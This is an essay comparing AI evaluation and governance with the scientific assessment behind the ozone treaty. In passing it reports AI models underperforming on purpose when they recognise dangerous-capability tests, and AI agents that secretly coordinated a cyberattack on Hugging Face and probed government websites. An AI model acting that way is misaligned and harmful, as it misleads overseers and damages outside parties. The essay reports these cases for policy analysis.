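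Benchmarks can also contain errors that push scores in opposite directions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to repair faults in real software. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, so a model that solved every problem correctly might score only 84%. But OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which makes scores too high. Nobody could tell from a score of 80% alone whether it understated or overstated a model's real ability.

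OpenAI's audit resembles the work of Rowland's group on the Dobson stations, which also had to look for several kinds of fault in the same record. The ozone faults were easier to separate because a recalibration caused a sudden jump and the darkening plate caused a slow drift, whereas a memorised answer looks just like a good one.

Another difficulty, reported by the UN Panel, is that models may recognise when they are being tested and could then underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, either on instruction or of their own accord. Ozone research had no equivalent problem, because measuring the ozone over Halley did not change it. Running more tests does not remove the error this causes in AI tests, because every test that a model recognises may be wrong in the same direction, just as an error in Dobson No. 83 could have spread to every station calibrated against it. Researchers are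 trying to get round this by examining models' internal workings, but for most commercial models they need the developer's permission.

AI evaluators have one advantage over the Trends Panel, which could only correct old records because nobody could measure the air of 1970 again. Evaluators can give a new test to an old model if its developer has kept it, and anyone can do so with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download. If a benchmark turns out to be faulty, evaluators can often use a better one to rebuild the whole series of results.

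AI does fairly well on this first condition. METR and OpenAI both found and published serious faults in important measures. But the tests are least reliable for the newest models, which governments most need to understand.

### Access to the raw records

Jon Shanklin could check his readings from Halley against those from other Antarctic stations because a data centre in Canada published ozone measurements from around the world. AI has no such archive. According to the UN Panel, companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, the UN Panel writes, assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

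METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, came closer to a reanalysis, examining how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and Digital Trends' *UN panel warns that current AI safety measures cannot keep up* reports that they had secretly built a message board to coordinate their hacking. Investigators could hardly have reconstructed this from test scores. But the records belonged to OpenAI, so METR presumably needed its permission to see them. The UN Panel depended on METR and the two companies, and nobody without the same access could check the Panel's account from scratch.

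The open records in the Canadian archive let ozone scientists find errors that the people running the instruments had missed or never reported. But open records did not guarantee good results, and faulty South Pole figures in the archive misled NASA for months.

Outsiders could also check emissions by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 Stephen Montzka's team could infer new CFC-11 emissions from air samples, without needing any factory's records. An AI system leaves a similar trace only if it affects somebody outside the company. That happened in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face was in much the same position as the Korean station downwind of the Chinese factories. If the agents had broken into only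 OpenAI's own systems, outsiders would have had to rely on the company to discover the break-in and disclose it.

Pooling incident reports would help, because the UN Panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already keep databases, and European law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. However, each report is limited by the account its author chose to give, whereas the Trends Panel made progress by examining the calibrations behind the published ozone figures.

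Companies have some good reasons for not publishing everything. Once a test is public, models can learn the answers, so evaluators increasingly keep their questions secret. Records of how people use AI contain private information, and no common standard yet exists for analysing them without exposing users. Others could use the logs of a successful cyberattack to repeat it. An AI archive would therefore have to be open only to approved investigators, and someone other than the companies would have to approve them.

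Open-weight models have the opposite problem. Anyone can test them, but their developers cannot see how people use them, so the record is missing data on their effects.

AI falls well short of this second condition. Governments could probably make the fastest progress here, because giving investigators a legal right to see records requires no scientific advance.

### A quantity to control before theory is complete

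Chlorine loading gave governments something to limit before scientists could calculate how deep future ozone holes would be. There are two obvious candidates for a similar quantity in AI:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine loading | production records and air samples | the hole appeared at about 1.5–2 ppb |
| Training compute | chips used, their speed and running time | indirect, and changes as methods improve |
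| Capability | tests of each model | closer, but only as reliable as the tests |

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model:

training compute = number of chips × calculations per second × seconds × share of capacity actually used

Computing power for AI is at least as easy to trace as CFCs were, because so few organisations are involved. The UN Panel reports that a single supplier holds 80% or more of the world market at each of several stages of advanced chip production. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

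A tonne of CFC-11 always contains the same amount of chlorine, but AI developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of compute. The UN Panel attributes recent progress partly to new training techniques and partly to extra computing while a model works on its answer. Suppose better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a model trained just within a fixed compute limit would match one that today would need eight times the limit. Governments could regularly lower the limit to compensate, but they would need a good estimate of how fast methods were improving.

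Limiting compute also addresses only part of the danger. Bengio said of the Hugging Face incident that loss of control requires three things: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. A compute limit affects capability but does not fix weak network security, which the UN Panel named as the immediate lesson of the incident.

Josephine Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes limiting capability directly, through thresholds that a model would have to meet before release. She argues that the Montreal Protocol worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. Her argument fits the treaty's later history better than its original adoption. The forecasts available in 1987 were specific, but they came from models that lacked the decisive chemical reactions. Chlorine loading proved to be the reliable indicator,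 and it guided the tightening of the treaty from 1989 onwards.

Leading developers restrict some models that exceed risk thresholds. But they set the thresholds themselves, and the UN Panel points out that there is no standard evaluation or outside verification. Thresholds also depend on tests that can measure the models. If a rule had been based on METR's time horizon, for instance, nobody could have determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol was above or below the limit. A rule could treat any model that is too capable for the test to measure as having crossed the threshold, which would give developers a reason to help build harder tests.

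No threshold for AI yet has the kind of support that the 2 ppb chlorine threshold had. Ozone scientists could use decades of measurements to see how much chlorine the air contained when the hole appeared. The Hugging Face incident is one data point. To get a threshold from it, assessors would need to know which other models had similar abilities and worked under similar conditions but did not behave the same way.

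So AI does not meet the third condition. Compute is easy to count but only loosely connected to harm, and capability, which is closely connected to harm, is hard to measure. Using both may still help, with compute as the basis for choosing which models to test closely and the test results as the basis for deciding what to do next.

A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release. CFC-12 can't be recalled either, but it has a lifetime of about a century, while a released model has no comparable limit. This part of the chlorine comparison should therefore worry governments more than it reassures them.

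### Rules and producers that can change quickly

Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to review the controls after each assessment and could tighten them quickly by adjustment. The UN Panel reports to a forum that the United Nations describes as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. The panel can tell governments that the evidence has changed, but no treaty requires them to reconsider anything in response. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a new international body to set standards for AI when he backed the September brief, according to Digital Trends.

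The UN Panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. Without such measurement, governments cannot tell whether a rule needs tightening. The parties to the ozone treaty could compare their controls with the amount of CFCs in the air, which is how they learned that somebody was breaking the treaty.

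Laws on AI can change quickly, but they do not always get stricter. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the European Union had postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Such a delay would have been much harder under the Montreal Protocol, because the treaty's last planned cut was to take effect automatically unless a large majority voted against it.

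The main recent step in the United States is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026, and NDTV Profit describes it as legally unenforceable. Voluntary promises can still have value. DuPont's voluntary decision in 1988 to give up CFCs changed what other producers and governments thought possible. But a treaty had already been signed and Congress was considering stricter laws, and DuPont could reasonably expect its competitors to face the same limits.

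AI companies can stop faster than chemical companies could. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites. Such a pause works at once, whereas chlorine from CFCs released in the 1980s is still destroying ozone. But a pause is hard to sustain. CFCs made up about 2% of DuPont's sales, and the company hoped to sell substitutes at five to ten times the price. A company whose main business is advanced AI would give up its main product during a long pause while rivals carried on.

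It is not clear what could substitute for general-purpose AI. The closest may be task-specific AI, built for a single purpose such as reading medical scans. The UN Panel writes that such systems bring measurable benefits where the task is well defined and suitable data exist. They could replace general-purpose agents in some jobs, as water-based cleaning replaced CFC-113 on some circuit boards. But many customers buy general-purpose AI because it can do tasks that nobody specified in advance, which narrow systems cannot do.

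AI is furthest from meeting this fourth condition. Better science would help, but it would not provide the missing treaty or substitute.

### The case for an ozone-style assessment

Several authors have nevertheless proposed the ozone regime as a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists the regime's Scientific Assessment Panel among possible models for a "Commission on Frontier AI", along with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and a similar body for biodiversity. The commission would bring experts together to build scientific consensus on subjects such as dangerous capabilities, the distribution of benefits, and the effect of regulation on innovation.

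The UN Panel now does much of this but, unlike the ozone panel, has no place in a treaty. The ozone scientists knew that governments would have to review the controls after receiving their report, which gave them a reason to answer the questions governments needed answered. For example, they compared five policies by their effect on chlorine loading, which showed negotiators that phasing out CFCs alone would not be enough.

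*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further and calls for an international body to oversee and develop advanced AI, under a treaty that could grow out of national moratoria. It cites the phase-out of CFCs as a precedent, saying that scientists discovered that CFCs were creating a hole in the ozone layer and the world agreed to stop making them. In fact, governments first agreed on a 50% cut and only later on a phase-out. That history better supports starting with modest controls and a fixed review date than setting up a powerful institution in one step. The paper also allows that other arrangements, such as a scientific observatory or an auditing body, could work alongside the consortium.

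The ozone model should also appeal to people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated, because the Trends Panel confirmed one of the two alarming claims of 1985 and rejected the other. An AI body with access to the records could likewise confirm or reject claims of dangerous behaviour and companies' claims that their models are safe. A body that only summarises published work is less able to do this, because it has to choose between papers that disagree.

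### The case against it

One objection is that the Montreal Protocol succeeded under unusually favourable conditions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) names three: a clear scientific consensus on the risk, alternative technologies, and economic arrangements that made cooperation attractive to developing countries. It also argues that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. It still treats the precedent as somewhat useful and suggests that technical cooperation on AI safety could play a role similar to that of the science behind environmental treaties.

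The first of these conditions was only partly met in 1987. Experts agreed that growing CFC use was dangerous but not yet on what had caused the ozone hole, and that was enough for governments to begin acting. A lack of consensus about the worst risks of AI is therefore a weaker objection than the lack of substitutes.

AI also has no long baseline of measurements. Ozone measurements at Halley went back to 1956, and the Trends Panel used 17 years of data to detect a northern loss of 1.7–3.0%. AI benchmarks stop being useful much sooner. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, the UN Panel reports that the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once the top score on a test reaches 95%, the test can measure little further progress. The UN Panel also describes the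 evidence on AI's effects on people as a set of snapshots that do not show how those effects build up over time.

This is a fair objection to copying the Trends Panel's statistics, but a weaker one to copying its approach. AI evaluators can see a rise from 36% to 95% without 17 years of data, but they still need to know whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. The Trends Panel's instrument checks are a good guide to that.

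The lack of a single cause for AI's harms is a harder problem. Chlorine chemistry explained most of the ozone loss, and CFCs spread so evenly that a kilogram did about the same damage wherever it was released. The AI harms the UN Panel lists range from deepfakes and cyberattacks to chatbots that encourage delusions, and they have little in common except the technology. Their size can also depend on the country. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show effects on employment close to zero. The UN Panel concludes that the same technology can produce different outcomes under different institutions. No single number could represent all of this, so an AI assessment would probably need several targets, each with its own evidence.

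The benefits of AI are also much larger and harder to replace than those of spray cans. The UN Panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and over 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by one system, AlphaFold. In 1987, American economists estimated that the benefits of the first CFC cuts were about 100 times their costs, so a tenfold error would not have changed their advice. Nobody can offer a similar ratio for AI, and the UN Panel says it is not yet known whether gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful about blanket limits, but it has little bearing on whether outsiders should be able to inspect the records.

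Rivalry between states may be the most serious obstacle. Commercial rivalry nearly weakened the Montreal Protocol because European producers suspected DuPont of a secret breakthrough, but no government thought its security depended on CFCs. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The American and Chinese governments both have strategic reasons to want the best models. The General Assembly excluded military AI from the UN Panel's mandate, so the Panel cannot assess the uses of AI in which states have the most reason to compete and the least reason to share data.

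The UN Panel has looked mainly to other fields for guidance. Its September brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Qinghua Lu, a member of the Panel, pointed to incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, but warned that these may not be enough for more capable agents. For a case like Hugging Face, air accident investigation is probably a better model than the Ozone Trends Panel, because investigators can learn from a single event with several causes and do not need a long record. Accident investigation is much less suited to slow changes that no single incident would reveal, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs. To detect those, assessors would need regular measurements that begin before anyone knows what they will show, as the ozone scientists had.
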